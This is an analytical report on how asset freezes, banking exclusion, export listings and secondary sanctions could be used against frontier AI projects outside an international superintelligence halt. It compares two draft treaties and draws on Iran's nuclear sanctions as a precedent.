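# Financial and secondary sanctions against frontier AI projects outside an international halt

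## How asset freezes, banking exclusion, entity listings and secondary sanctions work

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or investment that governments use to pressure people, companies and states outside their legal authority. Governments have used them against nuclear programmes, invasions and terrorist groups, and several recent proposals would extend them to artificial intelligence (AI). These proposals call for a halt regime, an international agreement whose members would stop developing AI beyond a set level and try to keep others from doing so. The aim is to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all or nearly all cognitive work.

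Members of a halt regime can inspect, license and prosecute at home, but they have no such authority over a state that has not joined or over AI projects under its jurisdiction. If artificial superintelligence (ASI) is as dangerous as the members believe, a single finished project could defeat the purpose of the halt even if everyone else observes it. One draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), concedes that its methods for detecting secret violations cannot stop a state that builds ASI openly. For that case, it relies on keeping the technology out of the state's reach and on enforcement, which starts with diplomacy and economic sanctions.

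What sanctions could take away from such a builder depends on what the builder has to buy, and from whom.

### What a training effort buys

A training run is one continuous computation that produces a model. A training effort is the multi-year programme around it, which covers chips, data centres, staff and successive runs. The best cost figures come from American companies and from two Chinese ones that recently published their accounts. A non-member project would need much the same inputs, perhaps at different prices.

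The most expensive known run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars as of July 2026, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023, according to Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, a dashboard that draws on the database of the research group Epoch AI. The arithmetic behind such estimates is simple. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, divide the number of operations in a run by the number that one chip really performs in an hour, then multiply by the hourly rent of a chip:

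cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Nvidia's H800 chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. At 25 per cent utilisation, a hypothetical run of 10^26 operations would need about 112 million chip-hours and, at $2 per chip-hour, cost about $225 million. Fifty thousand chips would finish it in roughly three months.

The final training run is the smaller part of the cost, though. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and 12.3 and 22.6 per cent at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Followers may be able to skip some of this work by learning from the leaders, which would make the final run a larger share of their spending. MiniMax's share fits this idea but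 Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle it.

Hardware is the largest cost of the wider effort. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, with servers making up 60 per cent of the total cost of ownership. Electricity is a much smaller expense. The inputs to Epoch AI's cost model (8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, 71 per cent average utilisation, 14 per cent overhead) imply a power bill of about $590 million a year. One gigawatt is about the current maximum for a single site. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle campus first, at about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment.

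Developers rarely own these buildings. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, and MiniMax rents everything it uses for research. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. One contract commits it to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice. A provider under pressure to drop a developer could use such a clause to do so within about three months, without breaching the contract.

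Staff cost less than computing. In the accounts Epoch AI compiled, staff made up about 15 per cent of MiniMax's expenses in the first three quarters of 2025 and 23 per cent of Z.ai's in the first half of that year.

Developers also need lenders, because they plan to build more than their profits can pay for. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion. Funds managed by Apollo led a group that committed $34.5 billion for Google-designed chips, and five data-centre projects borrowed a further $15.2 billion. The chip supplier Broadcom agreed to cover losses on most of the chip debt. Lenders charged 5.75 per cent on the largest slice that Broadcom backed and 8.5 per cent on the slice it did not back, which would also be last in line for repayment. If sanctions cut a project off from such guarantors, it would presumably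 pay higher interest or borrow from its own state.

### The instruments

**Asset freezes.** An asset freeze bans any dealing in a listed person's property within the sanctioning state's jurisdiction. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers these freezes. Most of its programmes rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, according to OFAC's overview of its powers. Typically, the president declares an emergency and signs an order describing whom the government may list, and OFAC then adds names to its Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List. Anyone in the United States who holds a listed person's money or goods must then freeze them and report them within ten business days. According to OFAC, the listed person keeps title to the property but cannot withdraw, transfer or use it without permission.

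A laboratory in a non-member state may own very little in America. What hurts it more is the ban on dealing: US persons generally may not transact with a blocked person at all unless OFAC authorises it, as Gibson Dunn's *International Trade 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) sets out. An American cloud company must end its service, an American engineer must stop working for the laboratory, and an American fund must withhold the next instalment of a loan. (OFAC can make exceptions for whole classes of transactions through standing permissions, or general licences.)

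OFAC applies a 50 percent rule because listing a company would achieve little if its subsidiaries could carry on. The rule treats an entity as blocked if blocked persons together own half of it or more, directly or indirectly, even if the entity itself is not listed. If a listed laboratory owns 30 per cent of a data-centre company and the laboratory's listed founder owns 25 per cent, the data-centre company is blocked because their stakes total 55 per cent. If the founder sells down to 15 per cent, the total falls to 45 per cent and the company is no longer blocked, even if the founder still runs it.

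Blocked persons can exploit that gap by restructuring their holdings, and OFAC has begun to close it. In March 2026 it published guidance on sham transactions, defined as arrangements that conceal a blocked person's continuing interest in property. Its warning signs include transfers to relatives, transfers close to the date of listing, and a blocked person's continued role in running the asset. The law firm Davis Polk argues that the guidance weakens a clear test of ownership and leaves companies unsure how much control is too much. Under a halt regime, such guidance would make it harder for a laboratory to shield its chips by transferring them to a friendly trust, but it would also give banks more reason to refuse innocent customers.

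**Exclusion from correspondent accounts.** A bank holds a correspondent account at another bank to make payments in a foreign currency. Suppose the laboratory wants to pay a chip distributor abroad $50 million, and both of their banks keep dollars at the same bank in New York. The laboratory's bank sends an instruction, and the New York bank debits one account and credits the other. (If the two banks use different New York correspondents, there is one more step.) The dollars never leave the United States, so the US government can stop the payment even though both parties are foreign.

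Under a regulation in the eCFR, the US government's online code of rules, the Treasury can impose strict conditions on a foreign bank's correspondent accounts in the US or prohibit US banks from keeping them. It publishes the names of the affected banks in the CAPTA List. According to OpenSanctions' *Correspondent Account or Payable-Through Account Sanctions List*, a listing restricts the bank's access to the US financial system but does not freeze its property. The restriction leaves the bank unable to serve customers who trade in dollars.

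**Exclusion from SWIFT.** SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions among more than 11,000 financial institutions but holds no money. Because it is based in Belgium, the European Union can legally order it to disconnect a bank, while the United States can only press for disconnection. A disconnected bank may still have correspondent accounts, but it has to use slower or less trusted channels to reach them, or route payments through a bank that is still connected. The measure therefore does most damage when it covers nearly all of a country's large banks and those banks also lose their correspondent accounts.

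**Entity listings.** The Commerce Department runs the Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed party items covered by US export rules, and for many entries the department routinely refuses licences. A listing does not freeze money or stop American companies from buying from the listed party, and it does not automatically cover subsidiaries. In September 2025, Commerce adopted an ownership rule like the Treasury's, but suspended it weeks later.

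On its own, the Entity List would not cover most AI chips, because the leading factories are in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule extends US licensing to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. Commerce applies the rule to a listed company by adding a special footnote to the company's entry. A foreign factory that makes a chip with American design software or machines then needs a US licence before it can knowingly supply that company. Practically every advanced chip factory uses such software or machines. The rule is harder to apply to remote access, because US export rules have mostly treated renting computing time as a service and not as the export of a chip.

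**Investment bans.** Since January 2025 a US programme has prohibited some American investments in Chinese companies that work on semiconductors, AI or quantum technology, and required investors to notify the Treasury of others. Congress gave the programme a permanent basis in December 2025 with the COINS Act, which Cleary Gottlieb's *New Guidance Issued and Changes Underway for U.S. Outbound Investment Regime* (2026) describes. The programme covers share purchases, joint ventures and loans that carry ownership-like rights, and the Treasury can force an investor to sell. The exceptions are wide and include publicly traded securities and, under the new law, ordinary bank lending and payment processing. MiniMax and Z.ai both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so an American fund that could not have joined a private funding round could ordinarily buy their shares on the exchange. Such a ban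 keeps out early money and the expertise that often comes with it, but does little to a company that is already publicly traded.

The table sets these measures against what a training effort buys.

| Input | Usual suppliers | Measure with most reach | Where the reach ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | US designers, Taiwanese factories, Korean and US memory makers | Entity List entry with the foreign direct product rule | Chips already delivered, smuggled or made at home |
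| Rented computing | Cloud and data-centre companies | Asset freeze, where the landlord is American | Landlords elsewhere |
| Buildings and electrical equipment | Local builders, foreign manufacturers | Loss of correspondent accounts, for imports | Local work paid in local currency |
| Electricity | Local utilities | Almost none | Nearly the whole bill |
| Staff | Own nationals, some foreigners | Asset freeze, for US persons | Everyone else |
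| Capital | Funds, banks, supplier guarantees | Investment ban or asset freeze | State budgets and domestic banks |

Chips are a non-member's largest cost and the input with the fewest substitutes. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on the company's own Ascend chips, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Several other rows also end with a willing seller in a third country. Most of the measures so far are primary sanctions, which bind the sanctioning state's own people, companies, banks and territory. A landlord in one neutral country who takes payment through a bank in another may have no duty to obey them.

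### The third-country bank's choice

Secondary sanctions address that seller by threatening to penalize third-country firms or banks for dealing with a sanctioned target, even when the deal has no link to the sanctioning state. The Treasury's usual penalty is to close the bank's correspondent accounts or put the bank itself on the blocking list, both described above.

Imagine a mid-sized bank in a country that has taken no side. A listed AI laboratory keeps an account there, and the account earns the bank $2 million a year. Its dollar business earns $300 million a year, and the directors reckon that losing access to dollars would cost them $1.5 billion before the bank recovered. If they care only about money, they keep the laboratory as a customer when

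π > p × L

where π is the yearly profit from the target, p is the probability of a penalty within the year, and L is the loss if the penalty comes. Here the two sides balance at p = 2 ÷ 1,500, about 0.13 per cent. Suppose the directors see a 10 per cent chance that the Treasury notices the account and a 10 per cent chance that it then acts. Multiplied together these make 1 per cent, the expected loss is $15 million, and the bank closes the account. The Treasury has spent nothing and need never carry out the threat.

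The same calculation shows that the threat can fail if the frontier project is a large customer. Suppose payments on the scale of Anthropic's SpaceX contract, $15 billion a year, passed through the bank and it kept half a per cent. The account would then earn $75 million, the break-even probability would rise to 5 per cent, and a bank that expected a 1 per cent risk would keep the business. The probability of being cut off can fall sharply if front companies hide the customer, or if the bank is so large that cutting it off would hurt the sanctioning state's own exporters and everyone knows it. L can also be close to zero for a small bank with no dollar business, and a government that wants the payments to go through can set up such a bank.

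Governments can also change the bank's incentives directly. A non-member can compensate the bank for its risk or order a state-owned bank to make the payment. The bank's home state can pass a blocking law, which forbids firms to obey another country's sanctions or lets them recover the losses these cause, so the bank also faces a penalty for closing the account. The United States has tried to put pressure on the home government instead. In August 2025 it announced "secondary tariffs" on all Indian goods over India's purchases of Russian oil. In February 2026, according to Gibson Dunn, President Trump said that India would stop buying the oil in return for lower duties.

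The hardest condition for a halt regime to meet is that every bank the laboratory could use must expect to lose more than it gains by serving it, because the laboratory needs only one willing bank. Even then, that bank must obtain a currency that chip suppliers accept, and the suppliers weigh their own gains and losses. A cloud company with one enormous tenant has a lot to gain from serving it (a large π), while a chip manufacturer that depends on American machines has an enormous amount to lose from sanctions (a very large L).

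Such threats also affect people they were never meant for. A bank cannot always tell a permitted payment from a forbidden one, and checking costs money, so it may overcomply by dropping a whole class of customers whose business is lawful. The law firm Willkie (2019) reported that some financial institutions had rejected transactions that general licences allowed. Overcompliance would also be a problem for a regime that wanted non-members to keep buying permitted AI tools.

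### Three aims

Whether sanctions work depends on their aim. One aim is to get a non-member government to shut its project down or join the halt. Economic harm then counts as success only if it leads the government to do one of these. A government that regards ASI as a matter of survival may accept a great deal of harm.

Sanctions can reduce a project's capacity without changing the government's will to continue. By this measure they succeed if the project gets fewer chips, pays more for them or finishes later, even if its leaders vow never to stop. The effect is best measured in computing power and months of delay. In most disputes a partial reduction is useful because a poorer army fights less well. It is less useful to a halt regime, because a project that reaches ASI two years late still reaches it. The value of the delay depends on what the regime's members do with the time.

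These two aims can conflict. A government will stop in exchange for relief only if it believes that relief will come, so sanctions meant to change its decision have to be easy to lift. Gibson Dunn notes that a president could rescind nearly all of the recent US measures against Russia "with the stroke of a pen", whereas lifting some of those on Syria required an act of Congress. Sanctions that are easy to lift are more useful in bargaining, but a project's backers can also wait for them to lapse, after which the supply of chips resumes.

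Sanctions may also deter other governments from leaving the halt or hosting a laboratory that has left. A government considering either will look at what the target suffered and whether the members kept up the pressure when it began to cost them money. Sanctions can deter others even if they fail to stop the project they target, but evidence of this is hard to find because a government that decides against a project seldom announces it.

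## Two draft agreements that would sanction AI projects outside a halt

Two groups have drafted agreements whose members would use financial and secondary sanctions against AI projects outside a halt. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, want the United States and China to lead. Researchers at Conjecture, an AI company in London, and ControlAI, a campaign group, want middle powers to begin without either country. The plans are compatible because the second group is mainly concerned with how to push states into an inspection system, and suggests MIRI's as an adequate one.

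MIRI published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* in September 2025 as a companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft acknowledges that its writers were neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* followed in November with a revised version, but the enforcement rules hardly changed. One difference is that *Article XII* of the September text requires the agreement's governing council to review each use of force and report on it to a conference of all members, while the November text requires only the review.

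### The draft led by the United States and China

Article I bars each member from developing ASI and requires it to prevent anyone in its territory from doing so. A member's duty toward non-member states is much weaker. It "assists, or does not impede, reasonable measures" by other members to dissuade and prevent development in those states. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) confirms that members need not enforce the ban against states that have not signed.

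Suppose the United States freezes the assets of a laboratory in a non-member state, and a bank in another member state keeps handling the laboratory's payments. If the bank's government passed a blocking law to protect it, that government would plainly be impeding the American measure. If it did nothing, it could argue that it had complied with the agreement. The word "or" could therefore leave a large gap in the sanctions.

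Article VIII closes part of the gap. It bars members from assisting prohibited research by funding it, hosting it or procuring for it. In an essay on non-member states, MIRI reads this duty as binding members' citizens and companies wherever they operate. On that reading, a loan for such research would be illegal in every member state. It is less clear whether a bank assists the research by processing the laboratory's payment for steel or electricity.

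The agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, and under Article II members would presume that unauthorised training above this limit aims at ASI. The limit is a hundredth of the hypothetical 10^26 run described earlier. On the same assumptions, a run at the limit would cost about $2.25 million and take a thousand chips roughly seven weeks. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, used three times as much computing as the limit allows. A modest domestic budget can cover a project of this size without foreign loans. Financial sanctions would therefore have the least effect on the smallest prohibited projects, which members would have to stop mainly by denying them chips.

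Article XII allows any member to take Protective Actions (cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, or military strikes on AI hardware) if there is credible evidence that a state or company is developing ASI or is about to. These are a last resort. Members should first try measures such as trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans, and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

Members may skip these steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". The drafters define neither term, and the government that wants to act is the first to decide whether its situation qualifies. The drafters also argue that the speed of the threat may make pre-emption necessary, so a government could call almost any advanced project time-sensitive. The article sets no minimum period for sanctions to work.

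The draft places safeguards on the use of force that it does not place on sanctions. A member that disables a data centre must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the activity has ended, once the owner verifiably surrenders or destroys the chips, or once it decides for itself that the threat has passed. The council then reviews the action. A member that freezes the laboratory's bank accounts has none of these duties. Members also promise not to retaliate against one another's Protective Actions, but they make no such promise about sanctions, beyond the general duty in Article I. Presumably sanctions lack these safeguards because governments already impose them under their own laws. Even so, it is odd that sanctions have fewer rules than force, since they are milder and members would use them first and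 most often.

MIRI's team does not expect to need sanctions against many states. It argues that most countries with many advanced chips depend on trade with the United States, China or both, and would respond to inducements, including supervised access to computing for permitted uses. Holdouts would lose their supply of chips, and members would ban the holdouts' AI services. The same essay cites Iran and North Korea as good examples of how the world can deal with holdouts. The November paper is less positive about North Korea, acknowledging that the penalties did not stop its nuclear programme. The paper's draft agreement would make leaving harder by requiring a departing member to give twelve months' notice and, in that time, remove or disable its large chip clusters.

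### The draft led by middle powers

The draft agreement from Conjecture and ControlAI assumes that the United States and China may both refuse to stop. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of their AI services. If a non-member pursued more dangerous research outside the inspection system, the penalties would rise from stricter export controls to targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo and finally full economic isolation. Targeted sanctions might freeze the assets of one laboratory and its directors, while an embargo would also hurt companies that have nothing to do with AI. In extreme cases members could claim a right of self-defence, arguing that the most dangerous research is an imminent threat comparable to an armed attack.

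Under MIRI's draft, each member chooses its own sanctions. Under the other draft, members would agree in advance on a series of red lines and the penalty for crossing each, and would impose the penalty together. A government outside the agreement could then see what penalty its next step would bring. The draft also predicts that acting together would spread any retaliation across the whole coalition, so that no exporter bears it alone.

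The agreement takes effect only when its signatories account for at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population. The population threshold is harder for rich countries to meet. The European Union currently has roughly 18 per cent of world GDP but less than 6 per cent of world population. If Japan, Britain, South Korea and Canada joined it, the group would easily meet the GDP threshold but fall well short on population. The EU and India together would meet both thresholds.

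The threshold is meant to be high enough to put real pressure on a superpower but low enough to reach without one. It also makes signing early less risky, because a government can learn who else is willing before it antagonises anyone. The drafters hope each superpower will later see that it could badly weaken its rival by joining first and isolating it.

### Who would hold the financial leverage

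According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. The two founding members of MIRI's agreement, the United States and China, would therefore bring about 90 per cent of that capacity inside the halt, leaving their targets with the rest. The middle-power coalition might have to sanction these two states, which would hold that 90 per cent at the outset.

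Financial power is just as lopsided. A coalition that includes the United States controls dollar clearing, so the Treasury could threaten to close the correspondent accounts of any foreign bank that served a listed laboratory. The Treasury alone would hold that power, and the other members would have no vote on how it was used. If China joined in, the laboratory would also lose the largest alternative source of goods, chips and payments. But if China only refrained from impeding, as Article I allows, its banks might handle payments that banks in New York refused.

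A coalition without the United States would have to rely on its own currencies, markets and suppliers. It could freeze an American laboratory's property in Europe or Asia, stop customers there from paying for the laboratory's services, and bar the coalition's own funds from lending to it. The laboratory would lose foreign revenue, which could hurt it, but it could still pay American landlords and borrow from American funds without using euro accounts or SWIFT.

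Banks in neutral countries would face threats from both sides. Take the bank from the earlier example, whose directors put the cost of losing dollar access at $1.5 billion, and suppose that losing euro access would cost it $300 million. The coalition threatens the bank's euro accounts if it serves the laboratory, and Washington threatens its dollar accounts if it refuses. Because the American threat is five times as large, the directors will keep the laboratory as a customer unless they think the coalition is more than five times as likely to act.

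The coalition's suppliers give it much more power than its currencies do. As MIRI points out, only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print advanced chips, TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all AI processors, and two of the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory are Korean. If the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea all joined, they could stop the growth of American computing capacity. But they could not switch off the chips already in American data centres, and the middle-power authors judged in earlier work that a superpower would probably build its own supply chain within a few years.

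### What neither draft settles

Banks need a list of names before they can freeze assets, and neither plan settles who would write it. The council in MIRI's draft may call for sanctions after finding that a member has broken the agreement, but only if the United States and China both agree. For non-members, each government would keep its own list, so the United States might name a laboratory that China left off. Members of the middle-power plan would need a common list to act together, but the outline does not name a body to compile one or settle whether a single member could block an entry.

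Disputes over whether states can veto punishment have defeated such plans before. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares proposals for international control of ASI with the post-war plans for atomic energy and finds some of the same obstacles. In 1946 the American negotiator Bernard Baruch insisted that no state should be able to veto the punishment of a violator, and the Soviet Union refused. MIRI's draft keeps the veto, which makes the agreement easier for the two powers to sign but harder to enforce against a state friendly to either.

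The standard of evidence for sanctions is also unsettled, because the "credible evidence" test in Article XII applies to Protective Actions and not to the sanctions that come before them. A member must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's call, but a non-member has no such duty, so the case against it would rest on satellite images, intercepted messages and defectors. Such sources can show that a large data centre exists much more easily than they can show what its chips are computing. Intelligence agencies may also refuse to share their best evidence with every member, although the plan requires members to act together and so needs all of them to be convinced.

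MIRI's draft gives an accused member 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, but sets no deadline for sanctioning a non-member. The middle-power draft saves some time by fixing penalties in advance, so members would not have to bargain over them in a crisis. Members would still have to agree that the target had crossed a line, and then each would have to act under its own law. European Union sanctions, for instance, need the consent of all 27 governments.

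The drafts also do not explain how sanctions would end. MIRI's conditions for ending the use of force could also be used for sanctions, since inspectors can verify that a cluster is gone, but a laboratory that gives up its chips still has its staff and methods. In the middle-power plan, a member that lifts its sanctions before the others can win the trade they are giving up. The target would not know what it had to do to have the sanctions lifted, or whether all the countries imposing them would agree.

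### Would Washington give way?

The policy analyst Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, sees no way that the American government would let another country dictate its AI policy. He argues that the issue is too polarised, that defiance would be too easy a political win at home, and that control over domestic development matters too much strategically. He praises the Conjecture and ControlAI plan for being honest about what such pressure would take, but thinks it infeasible because its members would stake everything, have no way to back out, and stand to gain a great deal by defecting. Leicht grants that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage, but thinks that using it would be economically suicidal.

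His worry about defection seems well founded. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* warns that Washington could respond with bilateral deals to thwart even a far gentler project, in which middle powers pool their purchasing power to support an alternative to American and Chinese AI. Middle powers are also getting other advice. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends that they build some capacity of their own without severing valuable partnerships, and a writer at the research group Forethought argues that they should use their leverage by helping the United States beat China. A deal with the Netherlands alone would cost the other members their hold on lithography machines, so Washington would not need to win over the whole coalition.

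When a reader raised the danger of bilateral pressure, Alex Amadori, a co-author of the plan, called it a good point that the first version had not dealt with. He suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. (Such penalties would also make governments more reluctant to join.) His main answer was that the coalition needs leaders who are deeply convinced of the danger, because Washington will have little to offer leaders who believe that, even in the best case, American ASI would leave their own state dismantled. Miotti (2026), the founder of ControlAI, makes a related appeal to self-interest in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, arguing that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

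MIRI avoids having to coerce Washington by making it a founder of the agreement, but this assumes the consent that Leicht thinks is unattainable. MIRI answers that states often lack the political will for a policy "right up until" they suddenly find it, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss. This is true of some policies, but that is no reason to expect the same of this one.

### Is strong enforcement necessary?

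Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that a treaty would need strong enforcement. They argue that a race to ASI exposes each racer to great-power war, loss of control over its own system, and a concentration of power that could destroy its institutions even if it wins. A rational government that understood this would race only if it expected others to race. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In their example, two states get 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing.

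Let *q* be the chance, in one government's estimate, that the other will hold back. Holding back is then worth 10*q* on average, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Holding back is better when

*q* > 1/9

so the government needs only a little trust. A sanction that costs the racer *s* would lower the bar to (1 − *s*)/9, and once *s* is above 1, restraint is better whatever the other side does. If these payoffs are roughly right, mild sanctions would be enough, and perhaps none would be needed. Katzke and Futerman suggest that once leaders understand the danger, the prospect of conflict may be "enforcement enough".

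The result depends heavily on the value of 2 given to winning alone. Suppose a government expects to control its ASI and dominate the world with it, so it values winning alone at 100. Even if it is certain that everyone else is holding back, racing is better for it by 90, and sanctions would have to reduce its payoff from racing by more than that. Katzke and Futerman would say that such a government is misinformed. They may be right, but a halt regime would still have to deal with governments that hold that expectation.

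MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) starts from this difficulty. It describes a plausible world in which the United States or China is fairly confident that ASI would kill everyone and the other has serious doubts about building it, while some powerful actors still want the wealth and power it promises, whatever the risk. The essay argues that deterrence will not work on these actors, so other states must make ASI impossible to build, as wartime allies try to defeat an enemy rather than just discourage it. This is a fair answer to the trust dilemma, but sanctions could help against such actors only by depriving them of chips, money or staff.

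### When a superpower thinks ASI is near

The middle-power paper concedes that its strongest economic penalty, complete economic isolation, might eventually fail to stop a superpower. It says diplomatic and economic pressure might be enough early on. But as AI takes over more of AI research, a superpower may become confident that it can gain a decisive advantage, and it may then accept enormous temporary losses for a chance at total victory.

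A reader pressed this objection, supposing that leaders in Washington or Beijing believed ASI was two to five years away. Amadori found the objection reasonable and replied that this was why the plan included more extreme measures, such as the right of self-defence. He said sanctions could still help in such a case by slowing the superpowers' programmes while middle powers prepared a more serious military deterrent, which he thought had a good chance of working. But his group had earlier found that nuclear threats against an AI programme would deter poorly, because the red lines would be unclear and a government could not carry out the threat gradually.

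## Iran: banking exclusion, the 2015 nuclear deal and its collapse

MIRI cites Iran as a good example of dealing with a holdout. Iran is the closest precedent for a halt regime's plan, because the United States and its partners used financial sanctions there to limit a technology programme. They cut Iran off from most of the world's banks twice. Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear work after the first cutoff, but after the second it expanded that work well beyond its earlier peak.

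The programme's core is uranium enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise that share to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power stations and about 90 per cent for weapons. Most of the work comes early, because that is when most of the other atoms are removed. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms for each atom of uranium-235, uranium at 4 per cent contains 25, and uranium at 60 per cent contains fewer than two. A stock at 60 per cent therefore needs very little further work to reach weapons level. Like AI chips, the same centrifuges can be used for permitted or forbidden purposes.

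### 2010 to 2015: the banks leave

The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran in 2006, after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, reported Iran to the Council and Iran ignored a demand to stop enriching uranium. These sanctions mostly targeted nuclear goods and the people and companies behind the programme. Financial pressure became severe only after the United States began to threaten banks in third countries.

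In the Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act (CISADA) of July 2010, the US Congress gave the Treasury 90 days to write rules for closing, or strictly limiting, the US correspondent accounts of foreign banks that did certain kinds of business with Iran, including business with Iranian banks already on the US blacklist. Treasury officials then briefed more than 120 banks and bank regulators in over 60 countries. According to OFAC, the overwhelming majority of those it approached changed their practices. The Treasury first used the power on 31 July 2012, as Export Law Blog's *OFAC Drops CISADA Bomb on Two Banks* (2012) noted, to cut off Elaf Islamic Bank in Iraq and Bank of Kunlun in China. Elaf reduced its Iranian business and regained its access within ten months.

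European banks were also careful because American prosecutors can charge a foreign bank with breaking primary sanctions if it hides an Iranian customer's part in a dollar payment. Several banks had done this for years by deleting names from the payment instructions they sent to their correspondent banks in New York. ING paid $619 million in 2012 to settle such a case, and Standard Chartered paid $667 million. In 2014 BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to moving about $8.8 billion for customers in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, mostly Sudan. It paid $8.97 billion, more than its profit for the previous year, and lost the right to clear some kinds of dollar payment for a year.

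If BNP Paribas had earned 0.5 per cent on those transfers, or $44 million, a fine as large as the one it paid would have made the business unprofitable on average once the chance of discovery exceeded about 0.5 per cent. Few compliance departments could assure their directors that the chance was lower than that. Many banks concluded that it was safest to have no Iranian customers, even lawful ones.

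### One bank for forbidden trade

Bank of Kunlun kept serving blacklisted Iranian banks after most others had stopped. It was a small lender controlled by China National Petroleum Corporation, a state company that did business in Iran's oil industry. RFE/RL reported that David Cohen, then the Treasury official in charge of financial sanctions, expected the bank's 2012 sanctions listing to have a "significant chilling effect" on its ability to operate anywhere in the world.

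Kunlun became the main channel for China's oil payments to Iran. It had little dollar business to lose, and once the Treasury had closed its American accounts, the Treasury could not threaten to close them again. China could keep buying Iranian oil while its large banks turned Iranian customers away and kept their own access to dollars. India similarly had its refineries pay for Iranian crude in rupees through UCO Bank, a state-owned lender with little American business.

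The arrangement put Iran at a serious disadvantage, since money held at Kunlun was of little use outside China. Kunlun also remained vulnerable to stronger threats. In late 2018 it suspended its Iranian business and then resumed only part of it, probably because a full asset freeze could have hurt its parent company's interests abroad. Iran later created its own special-purpose bank, Cyrus Offshore Bank. Israel National News reported that, according to the US Treasury, Iran's Supreme Council for National Security authorised the bank in 2021 and the bank secretly did business with Kunlun.

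### Oil, SWIFT and the nuclear programme

The 2010 law left a large gap because it did not cover Iran's central bank, which collected most of the oil revenue. A US law of 31 December 2011 closed the gap by threatening to sanction foreign banks that handled the central bank's payments. A country could keep its banks exempt by significantly cutting its purchases of Iranian oil, but it had to requalify every 180 days. Importers could therefore cut their purchases gradually, which lowered the risk that a sudden loss of Iranian oil would raise world prices. Twenty countries qualified in 2012, including China, India, Japan and South Korea. From February 2013 a further law required buyers to keep Iran's oil money in accounts in their own countries, where Iran could spend it mainly on local goods.

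In March 2012 the European Union ordered SWIFT to disconnect about 30 Iranian banks, the first time SWIFT had cut off most of a country's banking system. The EU banned all imports of Iranian oil from July of that year.

The table gives approximate figures for the economy and the nuclear programme. The last column shows the position when the 2015 deal took effect and most of the sanctions relief began.

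| | 2010 | Late 2013 | Start of 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude oil exports, barrels a day | 2.5 million | 1 million | Just over 1 million |
| Annual inflation | 10% | Over 35% | 12% |
| Rials per dollar, open market | 10,000 | 30,000 | 36,000 |
| Centrifuges installed | 8,500 | 19,000 | 6,100 |
| Uranium gas enriched to under 5% | 2.4 tonnes | 7.2 tonnes | Under 0.3 tonnes |
| Uranium gas enriched to nearly 20% | Almost none | 0.2 tonnes | None |

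Between 2010 and 2013, sanctions did great harm to Iran's economy but did not shrink its nuclear programme. Oil exports fell by more than half, while Iran doubled its number of centrifuges and tripled its main stock of uranium. Enrichment cost little compared with the state budget, and Iran built the centrifuges in its own workshops. Export controls probably made some materials harder to get, and sabotage destroyed perhaps a thousand centrifuges around 2010, but the total number kept rising.

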